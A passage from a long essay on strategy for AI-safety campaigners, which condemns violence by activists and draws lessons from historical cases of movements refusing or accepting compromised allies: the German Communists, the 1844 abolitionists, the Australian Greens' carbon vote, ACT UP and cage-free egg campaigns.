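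The experiments don't justify violence either. Attacking people would be wrong even if it worked, and the experiments measured only how people felt about a second group minutes after reading about stones and entrails, not what happens to a movement after one of its members hurts someone. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined the longer-term record in 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. Having an armed group on the same side did not, in general, make a campaign more likely to succeed. It was associated with lower public participation, which was associated with a lower chance of success. Their case studies found both benefits and harms, but no pattern that a movement could rely on. AI campaigners seek less than the fall of a government, but they also depend on large numbers of ordinary people feeling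 safe enough to join. They also need to persuade AI company staff, who are unlikely to listen to a movement that makes them hide their work badges.

### Distance without hostility

Moderates can benefit from radicals in this way only if people can tell them apart, and the similar names of PauseAI and Stop AI make that hard. PauseAI objected when Transformer's guide called such groups "anti-AI", because many of PauseAI's members like technology and oppose only the most dangerous kind. It can also be unclear who belongs to a group. In April 2026, Stop AI said it had removed Reichstadter the previous year, but he spoke at its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group. Elmore expects the public to get better at telling the groups apart as AI becomes a major national issue. Until then, companies that want to discredit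 PauseAI have a strong incentive to conflate it with Stop AI.

A moderate group should therefore keep its members, money and events separate, and say plainly which tactics it rejects. PauseAI US did this well in November 2025, when it explained what the founders of Stop AI had wanted to do and why it had refused, and disclosed the protest it had once worked on with Kirchner. This makes clear the difference in tactics, which is what mattered in the experiments.

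PauseAI's international leaders take a similar view. They borrow the activist Bill Moyer's scheme, in which a successful movement needs ordinary citizens, organizers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels. They see themselves as organizers and leave rebellion to others, but say they will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence.

Going further and campaigning against radicals who break the law peacefully would achieve less. It would take time that a group with a three-year timeline needs for lobbying, and it would give journalists a quarrel to write about instead of the danger from AI.

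Refusing all contact would also be risky. Stop AI's own members noticed that Kirchner had changed and raised the alarm. Outsiders who had no contact with the group would have known nothing until the police arrived. Elmore can keep refusing to protest with Stop AI, but someone in her organization should have a phone number for one of its members.

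## What happened when movements that expected rapid change refused alliances?

Some movements that thought their cause was urgent refused compromised allies and later saw something happen that they had wanted to prevent. German Communists fought the Social Democrats while Hitler gained strength, American abolitionists would not vote for Henry Clay, and the Australian Greens helped to vote down a carbon price. People who warn against refusing such allies can cite these cases, but a refusal can have caused the outcome only if the alliance was available and would have been strong enough to change the result.

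### The German Communists, 1928–1933

In the summer of 1928, the Communist International (Comintern), through which Moscow directed foreign Communist parties, announced that the world had entered a "Third Period". The first had been the wave of revolutions after the First World War, and the second was capitalism's recovery during most of the 1920s. The Comintern now believed that capitalism was close to collapse and that workers would soon be ready to overthrow it. It saw the Social Democrats as the main obstacle, because they might persuade workers to settle for gradual improvement through parliament. It called them "social fascists", meaning that they were the moderate wing of fascism.

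The economic half of this forecast came true. The Great Depression began the following year, and by early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work.

The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) refused any alliance with the leaders of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), but invited SPD members to desert them. In August 1931, the KPD backed a referendum to bring down the SPD-led government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. The nationalist right had started the referendum, and the Nazis supported it. In November 1932, Communists and Nazis supported the same strike on Berlin's public transport. Daycock (1980), in *The KPD and the NSDAP*, found that the KPD's tactics towards the Nazis were ambiguous throughout, mixing cooperation with competition, although members of the two parties often fought in the streets.

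The Communists had reasons besides doctrine to hate the SPD. In January 1919, troops serving an SPD-led government murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, who had just helped found the KPD. In May 1929, Berlin's police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about thirty people while suppressing banned Communist demonstrations. But *When Social Democracy and Communism Acted Together* (Bois, 2020) recounts how the two parties campaigned together in 1926 for a referendum to expropriate Germany's former royal houses. About 14.5 million people voted yes, nearly four million more than had voted for the two parties at the previous election. The proposal still failed because it needed the support of half of all eligible voters.

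Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Stalin had driven into exile, wanted the German Communist Party (KPD) to ally with the Social Democrats (SPD) because time was short. In *For a Workers' United Front Against Fascism*, Trotsky (1931) warned that the Nazis might take power within months or even weeks, and that any plan for the next two, three or five years would then be worthless. The KPD's leaders said nobody could defeat fascism without first defeating the SPD. Trotsky agreed with them about the long run, but the KPD couldn't defeat both within a few months, so insisting on that order meant accepting a Nazi victory. He rejected a plan to found a better Communist party for the same reason, since that would take years. He compared the SPD to an enemy giving you small daily doses of poison and the Nazis to one about to shoot you, and wrote that you should knock away the gun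 first, even though the poison is also harmful.

He wanted a narrow alliance in which the parties would agree only on "how to strike, whom to strike, and when to strike", for example when defending factories and printing works against Nazi raids. They would share no programme, publications or banners, and would stay free to criticize each other.

Trotsky cited what the Bolsheviks had done in August 1917, when General Kornilov marched on Petrograd. They defended the city alongside the socialist parties that supported Alexander Kerensky's government, although that government had imprisoned Trotsky. On his release, he went straight to a meeting with Kerensky's allies to plan the defence. Two months later, the Bolsheviks overthrew Kerensky. This precedent can't have reassured the SPD's leaders, especially since Trotsky promised that the Communists would settle scores with the Social Democrats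 later.

The KPD therefore had two short timelines to consider. Trotsky expected the Nazis to seize power soon, so he thought the KPD couldn't do without the SPD as a partner. The KPD instead acted on the Comintern's expectation that a revolution would come soon, which made the SPD a rival to beat quickly.

The table lists the seats each party won in the Reichstag, the national parliament, according to the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*.

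| Election | Nazis | SPD | KPD | SPD and KPD together | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 12 | 153 | 54 | 207 | 491 |
| September 1930 | 107 | 143 | 77 | 220 | 577 |
| July 1932 | 230 | 133 | 89 | 222 | 608 |
| November 1932 | 196 | 121 | 100 | 221 | 584 |

On 30 January 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. Hitler's government suppressed the KPD after the Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and in June it outlawed the SPD too.

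The two parties could not have outvoted Hitler on their own. After the November 1932 election, they held more seats together than the Nazis but were 72 short of a majority. They would have needed the Catholic parties, which were very unlikely to govern with Communists. Hitler also came to power through private negotiations and a president's decision, not a vote in the Reichstag. There is little sign that the quarrel drove voters to the Nazis, since the two parties' combined share of the vote fell only from 40.4% in 1928 to 37.3% in November 1932.

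The KPD could still have made a difference without joining a government. In both parliaments elected in 1932, the Nazis and the KPD together held more than half the seats. No chancellor could form a majority without one of them, so chancellors depended on the president's emergency decrees, and Hindenburg's small circle of advisers became very powerful. From 1930, the SPD had tolerated a conservative chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, to keep the Nazis out, and the KPD could have tolerated a chancellor for the same reason. In Prussia, the SPD-led coalition lost its majority in April 1932 and carried on as a caretaker government. The KPD could have restored that majority by tolerating the coalition. Instead, the national government deposed the coalition by decree in July and took control of the Prussian police.

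A general strike might also have worked, as one had against a right-wing coup in 1920. But *German Social Democracy and the Rise of Nazism* (Harsch, 1993) shows that the SPD's leaders refused to call one. Hitler had taken office legally, and they planned to wait until he broke the constitution. High unemployment made a strike harder to win. They also expected the conservatives in Hitler's cabinet to restrain him or fall out with him. And they distrusted the KPD, fearing it would turn even a limited strike into a bloody fight with the army. Ending the KPD's hostility would therefore have removed only one of several objections.

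Friedrich Stampfer, who edited the SPD's newspaper, tried to bring the SPD and the Communists together. He held talks with the Soviet ambassador, who broke them off in mid-January. When Stampfer proposed a joint protest strike after Hitler's appointment, his colleagues were aghast at his naivety. By late February, two leading Communists had agreed to meet him, but the Reichstag burned the night before the meeting. According to Harsch, the leaders of the two parties never held direct talks.

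In a later report, Fritz Heckert of the KPD blamed the SPD and the trade unions for rejecting a joint strike on 30 January (quoted in Blick, 1975, *Fascism in Germany*). But immediately after Hitler's appointment, the KPD's central committee told its officials that the struggle against Social Democracy would continue. SPD leaders therefore had good reason to suspect that the invitation to strike was a trap.

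The KPD's refusal probably made Hitler's rise easier, but we can't be confident that an alliance would have stopped him. An alliance formed in January 1933 would have had to overcome years of hatred in a few days and then perhaps face the army. An agreement in 1930, when Trotsky first proposed one, would have had a better chance.

The Comintern correctly predicted that capitalism was about to enter a terrible crisis, but it misjudged who would benefit. Trotsky's forecast of a "few months" was slightly too early, as Hitler took office almost fourteen months after Trotsky wrote. His advice to form an alliance would still have been good, and anyone who delayed because the "few months" had passed would have wasted the time that remained.

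### American abolitionists and the election of 1844

William Lloyd Garrison founded his newspaper, *The Liberator*, in Boston in 1831 to demand the immediate end of slavery. This was a moral demand more than a forecast, and he wrote that year that abolition would be gradual in the end, however earnestly he urged immediate abolition. But many abolitionists of the 1830s hoped that appeals to conscience would soon convert the country. Instead, mobs attacked their meetings, and from 1836 the House of Representatives refused to consider their petitions.

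Garrison responded by rejecting electoral politics. He regarded the Constitution as a bargain with slaveholders, and thought anyone who voted or held office under it took part in their crime. In 1844, the American Anti-Slavery Society adopted his slogan, "No Union with Slaveholders", which meant the free states should leave the United States. He objected to participation itself, as do people who think it is wrong to work on dangerous AI whatever anyone else does.

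The free states never took this advice. Instead, the slave states seceded in 1860 and 1861 to protect slavery from Abraham Lincoln, whom other opponents of slavery had elected president. Garrison supported Lincoln's re-election in 1864, when the government was destroying slavery. His refusal to vote had not prevented abolition. His writing may have helped make Northern opinion more hostile to slavery, but nobody can say how much of that influence depended on the refusal.

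Other abolitionists wanted to use their votes and founded the Liberty Party in 1840. The party sought to end slavery in the territories and the District of Columbia and to stop the slave trade between states, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Liberty Party*. Its presidential candidate, the former slaveholder James Birney, won about 7,000 votes that year.

Texas, then an independent republic where slavery was legal, made the election of 1844 more urgent. James Polk, the Democratic candidate, wanted to annex it. Henry Clay, the Whig, opposed immediate annexation but became less firm during the summer. An abolitionist who cared most about stopping slavery's spread had a strong reason to prefer Clay.

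But Clay owned slaves. The Liberty men would not support him, and one of them, the Baptist preacher Abel Brown, called him a "Man-stealer" and a thief, as The Bulwark's *Third Parties, Political Purity, and “Throwing Away Your Votes”* recounts. They ran Birney again, and he won 62,103 votes nationally, about 15,800 of them in New York, according to DPLA's *James Birney and the Liberty Party, 1840 and 1844*. Polk carried New York by 5,106 votes.

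With New York's 36 electoral votes, Clay would have won the presidency by 141 to 134, instead of losing by 105 to 170. To carry the state, he needed just under a third of Birney's Liberty Party voters if the rest had stayed at home, or about two-thirds if they had all voted for either him or Polk. He would probably have got enough, because most Liberty voters were former Whigs, according to We're History's *Third Party Voting and the 1844 Election*.

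This arithmetic holds only if abolitionist support would not have lost Clay other states. He carried Tennessee, a slave state with 13 electoral votes, by fewer than 200 votes. An open alliance could easily have lost him the state, and Polk would then have won by 147 to 128 even without New York. Michigan's five electoral votes would not have saved Clay, although Birney's 3,639 votes there also exceeded Polk's lead. The Liberty Party might have helped Clay more by quietly not running a candidate than by endorsing him.

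Polk won New York by only about 1% of the vote, so many other things could have reversed the result. New York History Review's *A Deal Gone Sour* (2018) observes that historians nearly always attribute Clay's defeat to issues such as Texas, and questions whether they should. The Liberty Party's decision was probably enough to change the result, but so were several of Clay's own decisions. If he had opposed annexation more consistently, he might have won back the same voters without any agreement with their leaders, though he would have risked losing Tennessee.

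President John Tyler, who remained in office until March 1845, treated Polk's victory as a mandate for annexation. The Senate approved it by 27 votes to 25, so one senator's change of mind would have defeated it. Texas joined the United States that December as a slave state. The census counted about 58,000 enslaved people there in 1850 and about 183,000 in 1860. Many had already been enslaved in other states, but annexation gave slave owners a large new market and opened rich cotton land. Enslaved people, who could not vote, suffered the consequences of the abolitionists' refusal, because if Clay had won, annexation would probably have come later and might not have come at all.

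The war with Mexico that followed brought the United States more territory, and Americans began to argue over whether to allow slavery there. In 1848, most of the Liberty Party joined antislavery Democrats and Whigs in the new Free Soil Party. Its candidate, the former president Martin Van Buren, won about 291,000 votes, more than four times as many as Birney had in 1844. The Republican Party, founded in 1854, also opposed the spread of slavery, and its candidate, Abraham Lincoln, won the presidency in 1860. The country abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people.

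This later success gives the Liberty men a partial defence. They kept an antislavery organization alive when both major parties wanted to avoid the subject, and some of its leaders, such as Salmon Chase, became prominent Republicans. If they had joined the Whigs in 1844, their organization might have disappeared.

But the movement grew after it began accepting compromised allies. The Free Soil Party demanded less than the Liberty Party had, and Van Buren had opposed abolition in the District of Columbia when he was president. The minority of Liberty men who refused to accept this remained very few. The territorial dispute that helped the Free Soilers also arose largely from Polk's presidency. No abolitionist had wanted Polk, who supported annexation, to win, so it would be strange to say that those who refused alliances in 1844 had planned his election, the war and the political gains that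 followed.

Abolition came 34 years after Garrison founded *The Liberator*, so those who had hoped to convert the country quickly were wrong. But the threat of Texas annexation was immediate, and an abolitionist who ignored it to build a party for the 1860s gave up the best chance to prevent annexation.

### The Australian Greens and the carbon scheme

In 2009, Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme (CPRS). Companies would need permits for the greenhouse gases they emitted, and the government would limit the number of permits. Australia would cut emissions to at least 5% below their 2000 level by 2020, and by up to 25% if other countries made a strong agreement.

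The Australian Greens wanted much more. In a minority report to the Senate, they spoke of a climate emergency and asked for an unconditional cut of at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020. They hoped Australia would take that commitment to the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen that December. Scientists had warned in 2007 that global emissions needed to peak by about 2015 to keep warming close to 2°C, which left little time to fix a scheme that started badly.

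The Australian Greens argued that the emissions trading scheme was the wrong action, not just a weak one. The Tasmanian Times' *The Greens and emissions trading 4* sets out their argument that the scheme would pay polluters to keep polluting, and that any later government that wanted a tougher target would have to pay them billions more in compensation. The party's *The Greens and CPRS* cites Treasury modelling in which emissions would not have fallen for 25 years. The party summed up these objections by saying that the scheme "locks in failure".

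If that was right, passing the weak scheme could have been worse than going a year or two without a law, just as an AI bill that permanently blocks stronger state laws could be. But that depends on whether the scheme would have been harder to improve than to replace.

Green Left's *Greens* (May 2009) reports that the Labor government also refused to negotiate with the Greens over the scheme. Labor bargained with the opposition Liberals instead, and their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support an amended version with more help for industry. On 1 December, the Liberals replaced Turnbull with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. The Senate voted on the scheme the next day.

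Rudd needed seven Liberals to defy Abbott and vote for the emissions trading scheme, according to WSWS (2009). Only two did, Sue Boyce and Judith Troeth, and the scheme lost by 33 votes to 41 (Sustainability Matters, *ETS defeated*, 2009). All five Greens voted against it. If they had voted for it and nobody else had changed sides, it would have passed by 38 to 36.

Even with the Greens' support, the scheme would have failed if either Boyce or Troeth had gone back to her party, because the vote would have been 37 to 37 and a tied vote fails in the Australian Senate. The two Liberals crossed the floor when the scheme was going to lose anyway. They might have done the same if their votes had been decisive, but Abbott would have had far more reason to pressure them. A bill strengthened to please the Greens might also have lost both their votes. The five Greens could probably have passed the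 weak scheme in front of them, but they might not have been able to pass a better one.

Anthony Albanese's *Greens Join Sceptics To Stop Action On Climate Change* (2009) came out the same day, and Labor politicians have repeated the accusation ever since. Ten years later, Labor claimed that emissions would have been more than 200 million tonnes lower if the Greens had voted yes. If that is a total for the decade, it equals less than five months of Australia's emissions. The Greens can't be blamed for everything that happened afterwards, according to the Lifehacker Australia essay that reports the claim.

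Because the Senate had rejected the scheme twice, Rudd could have called an election for both houses of parliament and tried to pass it again. Instead, he postponed the scheme in April 2010. Labor replaced him with Julia Gillard, who promised before that August's election not to introduce a carbon tax. She then failed to win a majority and needed the support of the Greens' one member of the lower house and several independents.

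This gave the Greens the second chance they had hoped for. They helped design a carbon price, which parliament passed in November 2011 and which took effect the following July at A$23 a tonne. The same package created public bodies to finance renewable energy. But Green Left's *Labor rolled the Greens on the carbon price* argues that the carbon price was mostly the same as the scheme the Greens had rejected. If so, the Greens gained less from waiting than they claimed.

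Abbott attacked the carbon price as the tax Gillard had promised not to introduce. He won the 2013 election. Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014, just over two years after it began, but the renewable energy bodies survived.

The weaker scheme might have lasted longer. It was due to start in July 2011, so Australians would have lived with it for two years before the 2013 election instead of one. Companies would also have held valuable permits, and a government that abolished the scheme might have had to compensate them. The Greens feared that this would make the target hard to raise, but it could also have made the scheme hard to repeal. But Abbott had become leader by opposing the CPRS and would surely have campaigned against it. The Greens' refusal in 2009 delayed carbon pricing and made a broken promise more likely, but their votes did not cause the repeal.

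Global emissions did not peak by 2015, so the Greens were right to worry that governments would act too slowly. However, their deadline was for keeping warming below a particular level, and a country that misses such a deadline can still pass another law and benefit from each tonne of emissions it avoids. In 2023, for example, the Greens voted for Labor's limits on emissions from large industrial sites, which were weaker than they wanted, after getting the government to add a cap on total emissions.

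### What decided the cost of refusal

None of these groups turned down a generous offer. The SPD's leaders distrusted Communists and rejected a joint strike, the Whigs nominated Clay, a slaveholder, and Labor chose to bargain with the Liberals. Blaming only the radicals leaves out what the moderates could have done. But the radicals also made compromise difficult. The KPD wanted Social Democrats to abandon their leaders, and no promise from Clay would have satisfied people who wouldn't vote for a slaveholder. The Greens at least stated targets that Labor could have discussed.

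The groups differed most in how much difference their support could have made. The Greens' five votes could have passed a bill that day if two Liberals held firm. The Liberty Party's voters could have decided New York and with it the presidency. Garrison's followers had no such opportunity, because there were few of them and hardly any voters wanted what they did. The KPD had the most supporters, but it needed Social Democrats, Catholics or striking workers to act as well. We should therefore be less sure that its refusal was decisive, even though Hitler's rise was by far the worst outcome.

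It also mattered whether anyone could undo the result. The Greens had a better law within two years, and the abolitionists could regroup in 1848, although people enslaved in Texas could not get back the years they lost. The KPD had no second chance, because the Nazis destroyed it along with the party it had refused to help. A group that refuses an alliance in the hope of better terms can negotiate them only if it survives.

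A correct forecast of rapid change didn't make refusal wise. The Comintern correctly predicted an economic collapse but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Garrison's allies misjudged how long abolition would take, but building a separate antislavery movement may still have helped to achieve it. The Greens were right that time was short, but that was a reason both to reject a scheme that would be hard to improve and to accept one that could start soon. The forecasters most needed to know what would happen first. Trotsky saw that a Nazi government would arrive before a workers' revolution, and that everything else depended on stopping it.

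How these cases apply to AI safety depends on who the moderate partner was. The SPD was a rival that also opposed the Nazis, so its closest counterpart is another group campaigning against dangerous AI, such as AI ethics researchers or a protest group with different tactics. An AI company that warns about superintelligence while developing it, in the belief that a careful developer will do less harm, is more like Clay, who opposed the immediate annexation of Texas while owning slaves. A weak AI bill is most like the carbon scheme. An AI safety advocate could conclude from these cases that she should work with other campaigners but still decline a job at Anthropic.

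These three refusals are famous partly because something bad followed them. Few people write about a movement that turned down a bad ally when nothing much happened afterward. The cases show how refusal can do damage, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Movements that accepted compromised partners have also had disasters, and a fair comparison would include those too.

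## What happened when movements under urgent pressure worked with their opponents?

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. Many of the men who joined had little time, because they had HIV and no drug could then control it for long. To survive, they needed help from the officials and drug companies they blamed for their friends' deaths. Within four years, some members had seats on the committees that planned the government's drug trials. About a year later, the New York group split, partly over whether members should sit on those committees.

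### How ACT UP got into the room

Before a company could sell a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted evidence from small trials that the drug was safe (Phase I) and then from larger trials that it worked. Many people with AIDS would die before the larger trials finished, so ACT UP wanted them to be able to get a drug as soon as it passed Phase I.

On 11 October 1988, activists from across the country besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts their number at about 1,500. Some lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, and police arrested nearly 200 people. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the demonstrators had a handbook of more than forty pages explaining how the FDA approved drugs, so that ordinary picketers could tell reporters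 what was wrong and what they wanted instead.

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how a small group met FDA officials two weeks later. They kept protest theatrics out of the meeting and picked about five priorities for it instead of reading out forty demands.

ACT UP's most important proposal was the "parallel track", which would supply an experimental drug, while its trial was still running, to people who couldn't join the trial. Researchers objected that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that patients who joined only to get a drug were already ruining the trials. He said they bribed their way in, secretly took other drugs, shared pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo, and dropped out if they discovered they were on one. He argued that volunteers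 who had another source of treatment would be more likely to follow the rules.

Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran the federal trials, accepted this argument in June 1989. That month he also met Larry Kramer of ACT UP, who had called him an incompetent idiot in print. Bristol-Myers then asked ACT UP members to help write the rules for giving out its drug ddI, according to Treatment Action Group's *Storming Montréal’s Palais de Congrès, and Makeshift Battle Stations*. More than 25,000 people received ddI under those rules.

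Activists also helped change the evidence needed for approval. Delaney and others wanted the FDA to judge a drug by its effect on patients' CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, instead of waiting to see who lived longer. If later trials disappointed, the FDA could withdraw the drug. In July 1991 the agency's advisers voted five to two to recommend ddI, relying partly on CD4 counts. In 1992 the FDA formally adopted this quicker route as "accelerated approval".

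Activists had to demonstrate again to get seats on committees. In May 1990, about 1,000 people protested on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), some with signs insulting Fauci, according to The Scientist's *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990*. The researchers who ran the trials had offered activists an advisory panel but wanted to keep their main meetings closed. Epstein writes that Fauci made them open every meeting and give 22 community representatives places on their committees, including the one that decided which trials to fund.

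### How far protest created the access

Peter Staley, one of the activists who met officials, is certain that the demonstrations got him into those meetings. In MEAction's *The Inside/Outside Strategy*, he says shaming officials through the media worked because many of them cared about their jobs and felt guilty.

Pressure also worked on companies. Burroughs Wellcome, which made the AIDS drug AZT, treated Staley and a colleague to a very nice lunch because it feared what they would do otherwise, according to Gay City News' *Democracy, Politics, and Privilege in the War on AIDS*. Earnest discussions didn't lower the price of AZT. Activists then infiltrated the company's headquarters and later disrupted the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the stock exchange protest, the company cut the price by 20%.

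But the FDA was also under other pressure. In July 1988, three months before the siege, it had agreed to let patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs. Patients were already breaking the law, and smugglers were flying in drugs from countries such as Japan. Conservatives had wanted to weaken the agency for years, and *The Wall Street Journal* welcomed gay activists' demands for some of the same changes. A movement whose demands offended the party in power might have won much less with the same protest.

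The activists also brought the FDA and Fauci specific proposals they could agree to, which the demonstrations couldn't provide. Delaney's proposal even offered researchers the prospect of better data.

Protest became less useful as the subject grew more technical. Epstein cites John James, who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments and noted that the public could easily picture the FDA keeping drugs from dying people. But few people could judge whether NIH was funding the right trials, so the activists came to depend more on a few members who understood the science and had less need for large protests.

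### What the seats were worth

Mark Harrington of ACT UP spent four years as one of the community representatives, and his experience differed greatly between committees. In *Once We Were Warriors*, he recalls first joining a committee on the infections that kill people whose immune systems have failed. Its members were mostly younger researchers who welcomed activists' advice. Activist pressure helped start neglected studies, which led to better ways to prevent or treat a form of pneumonia, an infection that causes blindness, and several other diseases.

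In 1992, Harrington moved to the committee that dealt with drugs against HIV itself. It was the most powerful committee, and activists had much less influence there. The committee approved a trial of the drug saquinavir although the manufacturer hadn't established the highest dose that patients could tolerate. Harrington objected, but the researchers took no action. Some patients later developed resistance to other drugs because their doses of saquinavir had been too low.

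So the same activist could have real influence on one committee and very little on another, even though he had the same title and the same right to attend. The difference was visible only in what the committees decided.

The faster approvals had mixed results. In 1992, a completed trial of ddI confirmed that the drug's effect on CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit to patients. The FDA then approved a similar drug, ddC, for use with AZT, on condition that further trials supported it. In the most important of these trials, people who had already taken AZT for at least six months did no better when they added ddC.

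Worse news about AZT came in April 1993 from Concorde, a British and French trial. Researchers had given the drug to 877 people with HIV but no symptoms, and made another 872 wait until they became ill. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 93% of those who waited. The activists had won quicker access to drugs on evidence that was sometimes misleading, as Ellen Cooper, a former FDA official, had warned Delaney it might be. Patients who would otherwise have died waiting could still reasonably prefer to take that risk.

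### Six months without meetings

Women in ACT UP had much more trouble getting meetings. The government's definition of AIDS was based largely on illnesses found in gay men, so women dying of other HIV-related diseases often couldn't get the diagnosis, or the disability benefits that came with it. Drug trials also excluded many women. Sarah Schulman (2021), in *The Aids Coalition To Unleash Power*, attributes this exclusion partly to a fear of lawsuits that went back to thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that had harmed babies in the womb.

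By 1990, Staley and Harrington were on good enough terms with Fauci to have dinner with him and warn him about the coming NIH protest, but women in ACT UP had to occupy an official's office to get a meeting with Fauci's institute. Access also made some activists want to restrain others. That year, Harrington and a colleague, David Barr, persuaded ACT UP to stop women from protesting at a session of an international AIDS conference, because they wanted researchers to keep talking to them.

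In December 1990, after more pressure from the women, Fauci's institute held a national conference on women and HIV. As it ended, three of the women met some of ACT UP's treatment experts in the hotel lobby, who were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Members of the women's committee then proposed that nobody in ACT UP meet government officials face to face for six months.

Harrington was baffled that people who had fought for access to officials didn't want to use it. The proposed boycott of meetings would have lasted six months, a long time for a man whose immune system was failing. Women who could rarely get a meeting had less to lose, and a united boycott might have made officials deal with the whole of ACT UP to get its experts back. Although the boycott would have been limited and temporary, some members would have borne nearly all the risk.

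According to Pobric (2021), the experts left in January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which concentrated on speeding up research. Historians of the movement disagree about why the split happened.

Epstein emphasizes the expertise of the men who met officials. They had learned to talk about immunology and statistics, most other members couldn't follow them, and few newcomers ever caught up. One activist who wanted to discuss alternative medicine said a prominent colleague told him to leave the room, and described the experts as a wall between other activists and the establishment. Epstein suggests that this separation was predictable and perhaps inevitable.

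Deborah Gould, who belonged to ACT UP in Chicago and later wrote *Moving Politics* (2009), gives more weight to despair. She argues in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012) that as friends kept dying, members began to see work for one group of patients as a loss to another. Some men asked what prisoners or women had to do with AIDS. She quotes a colleague who thought such people weren't trying to be racist or sexist, but were desperate because "the clocks were ticking". She also thinks class mattered, since a man with good insurance needed a new drug more than a campaign for health care. But she told Kinsman, in *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, that the break was never inevitable. Members had learned to turn grief into anger at the government, but didn't know how to handle feeling betrayed by their comrades.

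Schulman concludes in her history of ACT UP that "demographics determined access" to officials, according to a review in Gay City News. She doubts that officials would have listened so soon to women, drug users or poor people, however much they knew, and cites the four years it took to change the definition of AIDS. She took no side in ACT UP's split but believes it weakened the group, and wonders whether ACT UP could have helped build a movement for universal health care if it had healed.

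Chapters in San Francisco, Chicago and Portland split over similar questions, so quarrels among a few New Yorkers can't be the whole explanation. Gould's account fits this pattern best, because members were dying in every city. Schulman better explains why some members got access so much sooner than others. Epstein's account implies that more teaching might have kept the group together, but teaching wouldn't have helped a member who understood the science and still couldn't get a meeting.

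The outsiders also won a broader government definition of AIDS, mostly through lawsuits, sit-ins and public pressure. From 1993, the definition included conditions such as cervical cancer, which gave more women a diagnosis and benefits. But the outsiders could also be mistaken. Members of the women's caucus denounced a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical, while several Black women who helped to run the trial defended it. In 1994, the trial showed that AZT cut HIV transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds.

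TAG became a skilled lobbying group. In 1992, Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS grant that NIH had made and wrote a plan for coordinating the research. Congress made the plan law the following year. The same law barred immigrants with HIV, under a Republican senator's amendment that TAG found horrible but couldn't remove. TAG kept protesting as it gained influence. Police arrested some of its members at a drug company's headquarters eight days before Gonsalves and Harrington watched the Senate debate.

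*TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) reports a furious dispute between TAG and its former allies in ACT UP over a proposed trial of new HIV drugs. TAG wanted to know how well the drugs worked, while its critics wanted patients to have them sooner. TAG may have moved towards the researchers' view because it had spent too long working with them. But it had also just seen disappointing results from ddC and early treatment with AZT, which were a good reason to change its mind.

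Combinations of drugs that could control HIV arrived in 1996, too late for many members of both groups.

### Do better cages keep animals in them?

Gary Francione, a law professor who wants to end all use of animals, argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that farm-animal campaigners who negotiate with food companies make the underlying problem worse when they succeed. He says the law treats animals as property, so it protects them only when this costs their owners little. Any reform that comes out of bargaining with an industry will therefore be one the industry can tolerate. When campaigners then praise the reform, he argues, customers feel better about buying animal products, and animal farming becomes harder to abolish.

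One deal came close to confirming his fears. In 2011, the Humane Society of the United States, which had been fighting egg producers state by state, agreed with their main trade association to seek a federal law. Producers would have had roughly fifteen years to replace bare cages with larger ones containing perches and nests, and the federal standard would have overridden state laws. Other critics said the deal would make cages permanent. Cattle and pig farmers also opposed it because they feared Congress would regulate them next, and the bill died.

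Starting in 2015, food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Groups such as The Humane League usually began by asking for talks. If a company refused, they organized protests and ran embarrassing advertisements until it agreed. The campaigns didn't need a vote in Congress, and a company that had promised could expect its rivals to face the same pressure.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for cage-free pledges, reported in 2024 and 2025 that companies had fulfilled roughly nine in ten of those already due. McDonald's met its American target about two years early. The share of American laying hens kept without cages rose from under 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, an increase of around 90 million birds at any one time. State laws such as California's caused part of that increase.

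The Alliance's figure counts companies rather than hens, though, and it leaves out pledges with later deadlines, including many due at the end of 2025. Walmart had said its target depended on supply, price and customer demand. That gave campaigners little to enforce, because only Walmart could judge whether those conditions were met. It later admitted it would probably miss the target. Kroger, another large grocer, replaced its promise with a lower target for 2030.

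Evidence that reforms make people complacent is weak. In 2011, Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that when American newspapers and magazines covered animal welfare more, demand for pork and poultry fell slightly, and shoppers spent the money on food other than meat. In a randomized experiment, Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur (2022) found that reading about welfare reforms had no clear effect on people's opposition to animal farming. Francione could still be right about the long run, because twenty years of "humane" labels may affect people differently from a few minutes of reading.

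Francione's own strategy has had little visible success so far. In Gallup's polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% did in 2023. He can blame the reformers for that, but there is good evidence that the pledges got many of today's hens out of cages, and only a theory that they harmed later ones. Cage-free hens still live in crowded sheds and die young, so campaigners would mislead people if they said the pledges solved the problem.

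### The climate partnership that lost the Senate

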